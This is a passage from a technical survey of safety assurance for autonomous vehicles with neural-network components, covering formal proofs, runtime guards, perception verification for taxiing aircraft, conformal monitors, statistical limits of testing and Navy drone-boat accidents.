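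These controllers all receive a few exact numbers, whereas a driverless car has to work out from camera images where the other vehicles are. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) considers machines that also contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. It states that "complete verification of realistic learning-enabled pipelines remains out of reach", and credits the point to discussions at a research seminar. This is expert judgement rather than an experimental result, but the contest results are consistent with it.

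Zheng and colleagues propose proving properties of small parts, connecting the parts by contracts, and using a Simplex guard to cover what remains. A contract pairs an assumption about a component's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs. A vision component might guarantee distances accurate to 2 m in daylight, and a planner might guarantee a safe gap as long as distances are accurate to 2 m. Together, the two contracts guarantee that the vehicle keeps a safe gap in daylight. If the manufacturer replaces the vision model, it has to show only that the new one satisfies the same contract. The proposal is a research agenda, and Zheng and colleagues list combining such evidence across a realistic system as an open problem.

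### Proofs without a time limit

A safety guarantee that lasts 20 seconds is of little use to a car on a two-hour trip. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes the time limit with two proofs. The first, which doesn't involve the network, shows that any controller whose commands stay within a certain envelope keeps the system safe forever. The second shows that the network's commands always stay within that envelope.

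The vehicle that must not hit a wall shows how this works. It can brake at 5 m/s², and it can still stop in time whenever its distance d is greater than v²/10. Let T be the time between commands. The envelope allows full braking at any time, and allows another acceleration u only if

d − vT − ½uT² > (v + uT)²/10.

The left side is the distance at the next command, and the right side is the distance the vehicle will then need to stop. (The last moments before it comes to rest need a slightly different formula.) A vehicle that can stop now can therefore also stop at the next command and at every command after that. We still have to prove that the network obeys the rule for every d and v with d > v²/10. This is an input-output property of one network, so the proof doesn't require computing a chain of growing sets. Most network verifiers accept only straight-line conditions, and this one is curved,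 so Teuber and colleagues built an extension to handle it.

Researchers proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios of vertical collision avoidance, and in others they listed all the regions where the network left the safe envelope. Proofs of a network's input-output properties can therefore establish that the whole loop is safe, provided that someone has also proved that those properties together imply safety. The ten ACAS Xu properties came with no such proof.

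The approach needs a known safe strategy and equations that describe the system. Engineers have these for braking and for some aircraft encounters. Any error in the equations carries over into the proof, so a vehicle with both proofs could still hit the wall on a wet road, as the guarded vehicle did.

### Proofs written by AI

The first of the two proofs used to require an expert. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games*, Kabra, Laurent and colleagues (2026) gave the work to GPT-5. The model proposed proof steps, a proof assistant called KeYmaera X checked them, and the model revised its attempt after each failure. It proved all five case studies, including a train with air brakes and a reactor cooling system, each within a budget of $24 in model calls. The proof assistant's own automation solved none of the five, and the cooling system had taken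 a human expert three days. In four cases the pipeline also worked out a safe envelope by itself. The systems contained no neural networks, but Teuber's method starts from such envelopes.

Proofs about ordinary software have also become easier to produce. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in mostly easier collections. Iris has been under development for more than a decade, and the model may have seen some of its human-written proofs in training, so the result is weaker evidence about entirely new software. A small conventional program checks every step of the proofs, so their correctness is not in doubt.

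Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, distinguishes the labour of writing a proof from the computation needed to explore a system's states automatically. AI can now do much of the labour for proofs like that of the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of code and about 165,000 lines of proof. But "a clever language model cannot make the state space of a system smaller", and the work in reachability analysis is mostly computation of this kind. A symbolic proof like those of Kabra's group can avoid exploring the states altogether, but only where the system has a regularity to exploit, as braking does and the weights of a trained network seldom do.

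A proof checker compares the proof with the specification, so it can't detect that the specification itself is wrong or incomplete. AI is much less reliable at writing specifications than at proving them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) had language models write formal specifications for realistic programming tasks, and only 56% passed an audit designed to find faults in them. The most common fault was that a specification constrained part of the required behaviour and left the rest free. Human experts also write incorrect specifications, such as Property 2 of the ACAS Xu networks.

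The model of the world can be wrong in the same way. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a vision component that leaves a pedestrian out of its description of a scene. The planner may then reason correctly from an incomplete description. Proofs that take less work do not solve this problem, although they leave engineers more time to test their assumptions against the real machine.

The software that runs the model is the part of a general AI agent with a clear specification. Donaldson and collaborators have begun a project called Keystone to verify such software with the help of AI. They can state exactly what it should compute, because a language model's output is a definite mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. A proof could rule out many errors in how a data centre carries out that calculation for thousands of customers at once. It would not show that the model's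 commands are safe, since it would still hold if the next command deleted a customer's records.

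## Learned perception and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all the proofs and guards described so far start from a measured state, such as a distance or a height, whose values an engineer can specify as a numerical range. On many vehicles, a neural network estimates that state from camera images. Nobody has a formula for determining which grids of pixels show a runway.

According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established way to model the range of real images that a system might meet. A verifier therefore has no defined set of inputs to prove anything about. Some proofs show that small pixel changes don't alter a network's answer, but they don't cover changes in lighting or skid marks on the runway. During operation, a guard can't detect an error in the network's estimate of the aircraft's position if that estimate is its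 only evidence.

### DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme

In August 2017, DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a programme on vehicles with learning-enabled components (DARPA, 2017). Existing safety standards were written mostly for systems that have a human operator and stop learning once in service. Showing through physical trials that a vehicle's accident rate was as low as a human's could take millions of trials and perhaps decades. Simulation would reduce the number of physical trials but offered little confidence about rare, severe events.

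The programme's central idea was continual assurance. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines this as assurance that developers provide provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate as the system and its environment change. They would also have to update the assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence and assumptions. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which the programme funded, points out that further learning in operation can invalidate an accepted case.

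DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the tests that ended the first phase:

- In the air problem, Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT Inc. on taxiing. On a small test aircraft, their software detected an obstacle and steered around it. It also stopped the aircraft when the camera feed was noisy or obscured.
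- On land, HRL Laboratories and an Army vehicle centre used a Polaris MRZR, a military vehicle. A learned component separated ground from obstacles in laser measurements, and a monitor measured how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model used in the safety proofs.
- Under water, Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an uncrewed submarine that inspected seafloor infrastructure without a map.

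DARPA's account gives no failure rates or number of trials, so these results show that the tools can work on real vehicles but not how often they do. The programme manager, Sandeep Neema, said important work remained before real-world deployment.

The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal lists about 25 tools from the programme. They include VerifAI, Berkeley's toolkit for analysing systems with learned components, and Vanderbilt's ALC Design Studio, which covers design, training and assurance cases. The portal puts eight tools under formal verification and only one under confidence estimation and monitoring, though a few tools in other categories also detect anomalies. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* also lists a neural network verification competition, presumably VNN-COMP, among the programme's results.

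In *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023) credit the programme with advances in formal methods and runtime monitoring, but say the field still had no framework for judging how thorough the new techniques are or which work best. They also found that most research helped developers, and much less helped the people who buy or maintain such systems. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) still describes the "reality gap" between models, simulations and physical systems as a major obstacle. It also says that learned components need new forms of specification, which suggests that the programme did not solve the problem of specifying images.

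### An image generator in place of the camera

Boeing's experimental taxiing network, TaxiNet, became a common test case for this problem. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a much smaller network for the same task, which later work calls TinyTaxiNet. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) Its input is a grey image of 8 by 16 pixels. The team proceeded in four steps:

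1. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known position and heading, along one 200-metre stretch of runway.
2. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from the originals. The generator's inputs were the position, the heading and two extra numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They then trained a simpler network to imitate the generator, because verifiers could handle it more easily.
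3. They connected this generator to the taxiing network. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can bound its output.
4. They divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next.

They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if its heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that when it starts on the runway within 10° of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards, which probably has no room to turn.

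The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. One version that the team rejected seemed to produce only views between the centre-line dashes. A proof using that version could have been equally valid, but it would have left out much of the actual runway. The chosen generator produced odd-looking images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, −1 to 1, so the team narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This was reasonable, but it made the proof's coverage depend partly on the researchers' judgement of what looked realistic.

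To test the generator, Katz and colleagues computed the closest image it could produce to each training image. Even the worst match differed only slightly, in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator represents that stretch of simulated runway, but not proof, because the taxiing network might respond differently to two images that nearly match. The team left other weather and times of day to future work.

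*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) has since replaced the GAN's arbitrary extra numbers with physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof over a range of those numbers covers a definite range of conditions. Its smallest taxiing generator reproduces unseen images slightly better than the original GAN, with 50,000 parameters instead of 2.76 million.

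They also verified a simulated car that uses 32-by-32-pixel images to brake for a stationary obstacle. They replaced the camera with an earlier team's GAN and divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, then proved 6,536 safe and found a collision in each of the other 3,464. Earlier work had left 38% of the cells unresolved. Most of the collisions are probably unavoidable, because even full braking would be too late from about 32% of the starting states. The analysis took 1,043 hours of GPU time.

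More accurate perception made verification harder. Akinwande and colleagues used their own generator and colour images to compare several networks for estimating the distance to the obstacle. The most accurate network had an average error of 0.17 m, but they could prove only 10 cells safe with it in about ten GPU-hours. They proved 120 cells safe with a simpler network that had an error of 0.38 m. All the images came from a simulator, and the researchers acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces".

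### A table of errors in place of the camera

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed Boeing's own TaxiNet, which has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. They replaced both the camera and the network with tables of the network's errors on 11,108 test images. This is the table for headings:

| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
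|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each entry by its row total gives a probability. For example, an aircraft heading straight gets a correct estimate with probability 4,748/7,035, or 67.5%. At each step, the model draws an estimate at random from these probabilities, the controller reacts and the aircraft moves. A program then computes the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35° from the centre line. This takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps, regardless of the network's size.

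Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line but heading right. It should turn left, but if the network estimates that it is heading left, the controller will usually turn it further right, past the 35° limit. According to the published tables, the probability of this happening in a single step is about 9.5%, including a few rarer combinations of errors. That would be alarming in a real aircraft, but the model is crude and allows only three headings.

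The team also added a guard that rejects an image when the network's neuron activity matches patterns associated with large errors. The guard accepted 82.1% of the test images, and the share of correct headings rose from 70% to 76%. In the example, the probability of the dangerous turn falls to about 4.7%.

When the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and it stops after ten rejections in a row. The modeled probability of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. It is that low only because the model assumes each image is an independent draw, but a dirty lens or a low sun could spoil all ten images.

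Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the test images are representative and that the mix of images does not change over time. A change in lighting alone can violate the second assumption. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives separate error tables for bright and dark conditions. For an aircraft on the centre line and heading straight, the published part of the tables shows 964 correct estimates out of 1,056 in bright light but only 499 out of 1,147 in the dark. A risk figure based on bright images would therefore greatly understate the risk at dusk.

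An error table works better than a generator for large networks, but it gives an average risk, while a generator supports a proof about every image it can produce. Neither method provides much evidence about images unlike those the researchers collected.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

While the vehicle is operating, a runtime monitor can look for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those in the training data. The monitor gives each input a strangeness score, for example its distance from the most similar training images, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Vanderbilt University's Assured Autonomy team based its monitors largely on conformal prediction, a statistical method that can set this threshold, as described in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)*.

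Developers first set aside n images that they did not use for training, called the calibration set, and compute a score for each. When a new image arrives with score a, the monitor computes

p = (1 + number of calibration scores that are at least a) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p ≤ ε, where ε is the false-alarm rate the developers will accept.

The method guarantees that a familiar image causes an alarm with probability at most ε. An image is familiar if it is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that they were all equally likely to arrive in any order. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores. With 999 calibration images and ε = 1%, the monitor raises an alarm only if the new score is among the ten highest of 1,000, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000. The argument works for any network and any score, and it doesn't require anyone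 to define what a runway looks like.

However, this guarantee limits only false alarms, so a monitor that raised alarms at random 1% of the time would also satisfy it. It doesn't limit how many unfamiliar images the monitor misses. Images taken in fog are not exchangeable with calibration images from clear days, and the monitor might catch all of them or none, depending on how well the score separates them from clear images.

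Conformal prediction can also give a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. For exchangeable data, the set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − ε. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies conformal prediction to a simulated taxiing problem with 15 possible states. A guard can allow only commands that are safe for every state in the set. But the probability guarantee also requires familiar images. In fog, when the network is most likely to be wrong, the guarantee no longer holds, and the set may omit the true state far more often than ε allows.

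Even on familiar images, the probability is an average, so a network might meet a 1% target overall while omitting the true state in 0.5% of ordinary views and 20% of rare ones.

A monitor that detects unfamiliar images can also miss wrong estimates on familiar ones. TaxiNet got 30% of the headings in its test set wrong, and a monitor calibrated on that set would accept nearly all of its images. Developers therefore need evidence of the network's accuracy on familiar inputs as well.

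### Six false alarms a minute

A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 600 checks a minute, so even a 1% false-alarm rate produces about six false alarms a minute. An aircraft that stopped at every alarm would hardly move.

The developers could choose a smaller ε. One false alarm in 1,000 hours would mean one in every 36 million checks. Since p cannot be smaller than 1/(n + 1), the monitor would need about 36 million calibration images to raise any alarm at that setting.

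They could instead require three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million and happen about once every 28 hours. But consecutive images from a moving vehicle are nearly identical, so one false alarm makes another more likely, and the true rate could be much higher. Waiting for two more images also takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

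How disruptive an alarm is depends on what the aircraft must do to stay safe. Boeing's test aircraft could stop on the taxiway when something obscured its camera, but an aircraft in flight needs another way to navigate until the camera is usable again.

### Checking the network against a simpler sensor method

A system can also catch perception errors by measuring the same thing in a different way. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex design to obstacle detection in driverless cars. The paper reviews four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In all four, the driving software failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it.

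In Perception Simplex, learned software drives the car while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The safety layer groups the laser points by geometry and has no learned components. If it finds that the learned software has missed an obstacle on a collision course, it brakes. It does not need to identify the obstacle, because the car must avoid trucks and pedestrians alike. This makes the task simple enough to analyse. The detection algorithm processes about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on a single processor core.

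The analysis gives a rule for what the algorithm is sure to detect. An obstacle of height y at distance x is detectable if

y ≥ ax + b,

where a and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. This rule leads to a speed limit. Suppose, for illustration, that a = 0.01 and b = 0. The safety layer then detects any obstacle at least 0.5 m high within 50 m. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.5 s, it needs 0.5v + v²/10 metres to stop, so it can travel safely at up to 20 m/s. If it must also stop for obstacles only 0.1 m high, the detection distance falls to 10 m and the speed limit to about 7.8 m/s.

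The guarantee applies only when obstacles are stationary and the lidar works. The safety layer also makes the car very cautious, because it has no information about where the lanes are and may brake for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) is a design meant to reduce this caution by letting the two layers exchange information. The safety layer tells the learned software about a missed obstacle, which gives it a chance to find another safe route before the car brakes. The safety layer also uses the learned software's estimate of the lanes, so that it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane but only releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes.

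Designers of safety systems normally forbid the safety layer from relying on learned components. Bansal and colleagues prove that a safety layer can use learned lane detection and keep its original guarantee if lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's output. The guarantee covers cases in which obstacle detection fails but lane detection works. They also prove that the safety layer must not use any output that the learned obstacle detector depends on, because one error could then make both fail.

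The tests used a driving simulator with faults that made the learned software miss a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a safety layer, but stopped safely in every run with Perception Simplex or Synergistic Simplex. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the car completed the route in only one run out of ten with Perception Simplex and seven with Synergistic Simplex. In a different simulator, where the driving software could replan after a warning from the safety layer, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

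These results support the claim that lane information reduces unnecessary braking, but they come from very few runs, in clear weather and with no traffic. The team has also not yet tested both directions of communication in one car.

The proof is weaker in how it treats independence. In the tested software, one model estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so glare might make both estimates fail at once. The paper describes the extra risk in that case as marginal, but its formula allows a large increase. Suppose a lane error causes a system failure with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. When lane and obstacle detection both fail, the risk of system failure is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with Synergistic Simplex and 92% with no guard.

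Both designs work because a solid obstacle has a shape that lidar can measure without any learning. Lidar could not check in the same way whether a network has read a road sign correctly or whether an approaching vehicle is hostile.

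## How much testing can show

When neither a proof nor a simpler sensor can check a network, developers can still run the complete vehicle many times and count its failures. This tests every component at once and requires neither equations of motion nor a description of what a runway looks like. But a series of tests without failures supports a much weaker claim than it seems to.

### The 3/n rule

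Suppose a vehicle fails with the same probability p on every trial, and the trials are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest failure rate they cannot rule out is then the solution of

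(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. Statisticians call this p a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is not an estimate of that rate, which may be far lower.

If all 21 of the X-62A's test flights were free of failures and counted as identical, independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate would be about 13% per flight. (The 3/n rule slightly overstates the bound for so few trials.) An aircraft that failed on one flight in eight would still have a 6% chance of completing 21 flights without a failure. Auto GCAS's development testing gives a much lower bound, about one failure in 560 pull-ups, because it included 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

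The rule works for hours as well as flights. To show that a system fails less than once in ten million hours, testers need about 30 million hours without a failure. One aircraft flying without a break would take 3,400 years, and 100 aircraft would take 34. One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied similar reasoning to a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for ten billion hours on average before it fails. At that rate, one test unit would take more than a million years to produce a failure, and 10,000 units running at once would take 114 years.

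Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely in service but can be tested much faster. A flight controller receives at least ten inputs a second, but if a system received only one a month and testers could run ten a second, they could reach the same target in about 16 days. Butler and Finelli added that judging whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it. A software agent comes closer to this exception than an aircraft does, since its developers can run many copies at once, but someone still has to judge the results.

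Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Modest levels may be enough for some military systems. If the owner of an uncrewed boat would accept one loss in 1,000 hours, 3,000 test hours without a loss would be enough, and 20 boats could complete them in about a week.

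### What a software change does to the count

A count applies to only one version of the software, so strictly speaking it restarts at zero whenever developers correct a fault.

The crash of the YFQ-42A in April 2026 shows how misleading a record inherited from other aircraft can be. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (Trimble, 2026), the company's president said its standard autopilot had flown 9.3 million hours. Those hours came from long-endurance drones that do not manoeuvre hard. The YFQ-42A used a new autopilot designed for a fighter's sharp turns, and it had made only about 43 flights by the time of the interview. Even if all 43 had been free of failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure per flight would have been about 7%.

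Developers who want credit for the testing they have already done can use a reliability growth model, which plots how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs and extends the curve. Butler and Finelli tried this on a program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after one correction to 0.08% after six. At ten inputs a second, the one-in-a-billion target allows only about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. Under the model, the program would reach that rate after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years because it would so rarely cause a failure.

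The Department of Defense recommends Bayesian statistics, which combine new results with earlier knowledge. If testers count their experience with the previous version as 279 clean flights of the new one, then 21 actual clean flights give them the equivalent of 300, and an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. The calculation is valid, but 93% of the evidence is a judgement about how similar the two versions are, which is hard to defend when the network has been retrained.

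A runtime guard reduces the amount of testing needed much more. The September 2025 guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the autonomy software when the vehicle carries a validated guard. Without a guard, testers would need three million flights without a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that an aircraft is lost less than once in a million flights. With a guard, an aircraft is lost only if the guard has to take over and then fails. Testers could therefore use 3,000 flights without a handover to show that the agent needs the guard on fewer than one flight in 1,000, and 3,000 handovers without a guard failure to show that the guard fails less than once in 1,000 handovers. Together, these results support the same one-in-a-million claim with 90% confidence.

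However, the test handovers must resemble the real ones. A faulty sensor might mislead both the agent and the guard at once, and handovers staged with working sensors would not reveal this. Butler and Finelli raised a similar objection to running several separately written programs side by side, because experiments cannot show that the programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter.

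### Conditions the tests left out

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the vehicle will meet in service. Suppose an aircraft fails on 20% of its flights in fog and never fails otherwise. Testers fly it 300 times, three of them in fog. They have a 51% chance of seeing no failures, in which case the rule gives an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. If a fifth of real missions take place in fog, the true failure rate is 4%. An enemy who learns of the weakness and waits for fog can raise it to 20%.

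Writing down the operating domain helps testers see that they have hardly any evidence about fog, but they still need to know how often each condition will occur. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from a non-profit institute that advises the Pentagon, argues that these frequencies are likely to be unknown even without an enemy. It also warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same moment. A network that misjudges fog may therefore make that mistake across a whole fleet, rather than in one aircraft as a pilot would.

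The domain can also change after the tests. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb meant for fixed targets such as buildings until crews worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. Similarly, an autonomous truck tested on American roads might have to drive on the left in Britain. It would need new tests for that, even though a human driver would need only a reminder.

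Even a fixed domain is usually far too large to test completely. Twenty factors such as wind, sun angle and snow, with only three settings each, make about 3.5 billion combinations, which would take 110 years to test at one per second. In the guidebook, coverage means the range of input conditions under which testers understand the system, not the code coverage of DO-178C.

Combinatorial designs cover every pair of settings instead of every combination. With three factors of two settings each, four runs are enough:

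| Run | Weather | Radio link | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Working | None |
| 2 | Clear | Jammed | Present |
| 3 | Fog | Working | Present |
| 4 | Fog | Jammed | None |

Any two settings from different columns appear together in some run. The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of factors and settings. For five factors with four settings each, 16 runs cover every pair, compared with 1,024 for every combination.

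But no run in the table combines fog, jamming and traffic, so testers would miss a failure that needs all three. The method assumes that most failures need only one or two factors, and that the vehicle behaves similarly at settings between those tested. Sparrow and colleagues consider autonomous systems too complex and nonlinear for designed experiments to guarantee adequate coverage. The Department of Defense still recommends designed experiments, which seems right, because they can make good use of 16 runs without guaranteeing anything about the other 1,008.

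### Simulation checked against live runs

A simulator can run millions of trials, including ones too dangerous to fly. A million runs without a failure put an upper bound of about three in a million on the failure rate, but only for the simulated vehicle. That bound may be a poor guide to the real vehicle's failure rate. The delivery robot kept to its path in simulation but strayed from it by metres on real ground.

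The guidebook recommends alternating between simulation and live testing. Testers explore many conditions in simulation, then repeat some of the tests live to see whether the results agree. They should compare the spread of the results as well as the average, and run the vehicle's actual software in the simulator where they can. If that software runs properly only at normal speed, the simulator loses much of its advantage. Testers can also work up through cheaper stand-ins before risking the real vehicle. The guidebook suggests moving from a simulated aircraft to a small drone and then to the X-62A.

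Comparing simulated runs with live ones is a good way to find errors that affect every run, such as a wrong drag figure, but a poor way to find rare ones. Suppose the simulator omits something that makes the real vehicle fail once in 100 runs. There is a 74% chance that 30 live runs would all miss it. To rule out such an omission by testing alone, testers would need about 300 clean live runs, as many as if they had no simulator. Simulation therefore reduces the live testing needed only to the extent that testers have other reasons to trust it, such as well-understood physics. The Department of Defense's guidebook is inconsistent on this point. It says simulation addresses "all operational conditions and edge cases", but also warns that a simulation's assumptions may not fully represent the real world.

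CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from a Washington think tank, recommends that the department supply testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, so that each programme does not build its own. Many programmes would then check the same simulator against their live results, which would help them notice rare omissions in it. But an omission that none of them noticed would affect every programme.

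### Searching for failures

Random trials rarely find rare failures, as Bak and Tran's work on ACAS Xu showed. Sparrow and colleagues think searching efficiently for problem areas is one key to testing autonomy, though it may not be enough.

Adaptive stress testing automates such a search in a simulator. A learning algorithm takes control of everything that would normally be random, such as gusts, sensor noise and the other pilot's manoeuvres. It scores well when the aircraft come close together, and loses points for improbable disturbances. With eₜ for the disturbances at step t, it looks for the sequence that will

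maximise Σ log P(eₜ), subject to the run ending in a failure.

The sum is the logarithm of the sequence's total probability, so the algorithm returns the most likely failure it can find. Without the probability term, the search might produce only implausible cases, such as a pilot who dives at the other aircraft.

In 2015 Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X and found near mid-air collisions in encounters with one intruder and with several. The method was better than random simulation at finding such events and at finding likely ones.

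A failure found this way proves that the simulated system can fail, and engineers can study it step by step. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, because it may have missed failures that exist. The 3/n rule doesn't apply, because the algorithm chose the trials. The method also assumes that the simulator assigns realistic probabilities to gusts and pilots' actions.

### Test data that developers have not seen

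A developer who has the test scenarios in advance can tune the software until it passes them, even without meaning to deceive anyone. If software passes all 50 scenarios in a test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 5.8%, because a version with that failure rate has a 5% chance of passing them all. But if the developer tries 20 such versions, and they tend to fail on different scenarios, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The clean record is then as much a result of choosing the version that passed as of the software's reliability.

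Testers can avoid this by keeping a set of scenarios secret and using it once, on the final version. If the developer corrects the failures they report, the testers need a new set. The method assumes that the secret scenarios resemble real use and that the testers can produce them. The Department of Defense recommends government-owned simulators, separate from the developer's, but also expects that vendors may withhold important data as proprietary. Data on enemies is even scarcer, because they conceal their plans and try to mislead observers.

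### Recognising a failure

All these methods assume that a tester can recognise a failure, which takes a requirement precise enough to test. The guidebook lists requirements for autonomous behaviour among the main obstacles, because they are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable. Its example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers might write "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which contradict each other. They might list the objects to avoid, but then the arm may hit anything missing from the list. Or they might drop the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, which leaves the designer with almost nothing to work from.

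CNAS recommends that programme offices, testers and operators keep revising their measures together, since a good technical score may not mean good performance in the field. This is sensible, but it conflicts somewhat with the need for a fixed standard. Testers who revise a measure after seeing the results can turn a failure into a success as easily as a developer who tries 20 versions.

A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. The Department of Defense describes a vision network that might stop a vehicle whenever it detects anything in a certain shade of red. The network would pass every test with a stop sign in view, but it would also stop the vehicle for a red barn. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that tests of whole missions cannot establish whether a machine's decisions are dependable. They want instruments inside the software that record what it perceived, what it inferred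 and why it chose an action. Building such instruments for a large network is still an open research problem, and testers may not know that a system contains a network. CNAS therefore wants contracts to require vendors to disclose which parts of a system use AI, to prevent what it calls "hidden AI".

### Two accidents with drone boats

On 23 June 2025 the US Navy was towing an uncrewed boat out of a Californian harbour when the boat sped up, passed the towboat and capsized it. The captain went into the water and was rescued. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the uncrewed boat had received an "inadvertent command" that turned on its engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

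Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026) reproduces a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* on the findings of the safety investigation. An operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that unlocked the boat's autonomy mode. In that mode the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to one. It zigzagged in front of the towboat and, after the capsizing, turned back towards it at speed, for reasons that Manson says remain unclear. The towboat's captain had no way to take control.

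The software was apparently following a reasonable rule in a situation that the test plan had excluded. The crew was supposed to enable autonomy only when the boat was well out to sea, so even thousands of hours there without incident would have been no evidence of how the software would behave on a boat under tow. The lock was what kept autonomy within its operating domain, and one mistaken message could open it. After the accident, engineers added a physical button to block such commands and made the boats display their mode prominently.

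The other accident happened the following month, also off California. One drone boat had stalled, and officials were trying to fix a software fault when another boat struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported in August 2025 that the boats came from two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. An anonymous source with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on human error and software failures, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Any vessel should be able to avoid a stationary boat, and the public evidence doesn't explain why the moving boat failed to do so.

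CNAS recommends that the department adapt its test safety rules for uncrewed vehicles, because they pose a different kind of risk to human life than crewed ones do. This could make tests faster and cheaper. But the June drone accident still endangered a person, so testers would have to keep protecting people nearby.

### Assurance cases

If testing alone can't establish a very low failure rate, developers have to combine it with other evidence. Sparrow and colleagues point out that the military already does this with explosives. It fields them after analyses put the chance of a catastrophic accident below one in a million or one in ten million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm such a figure.

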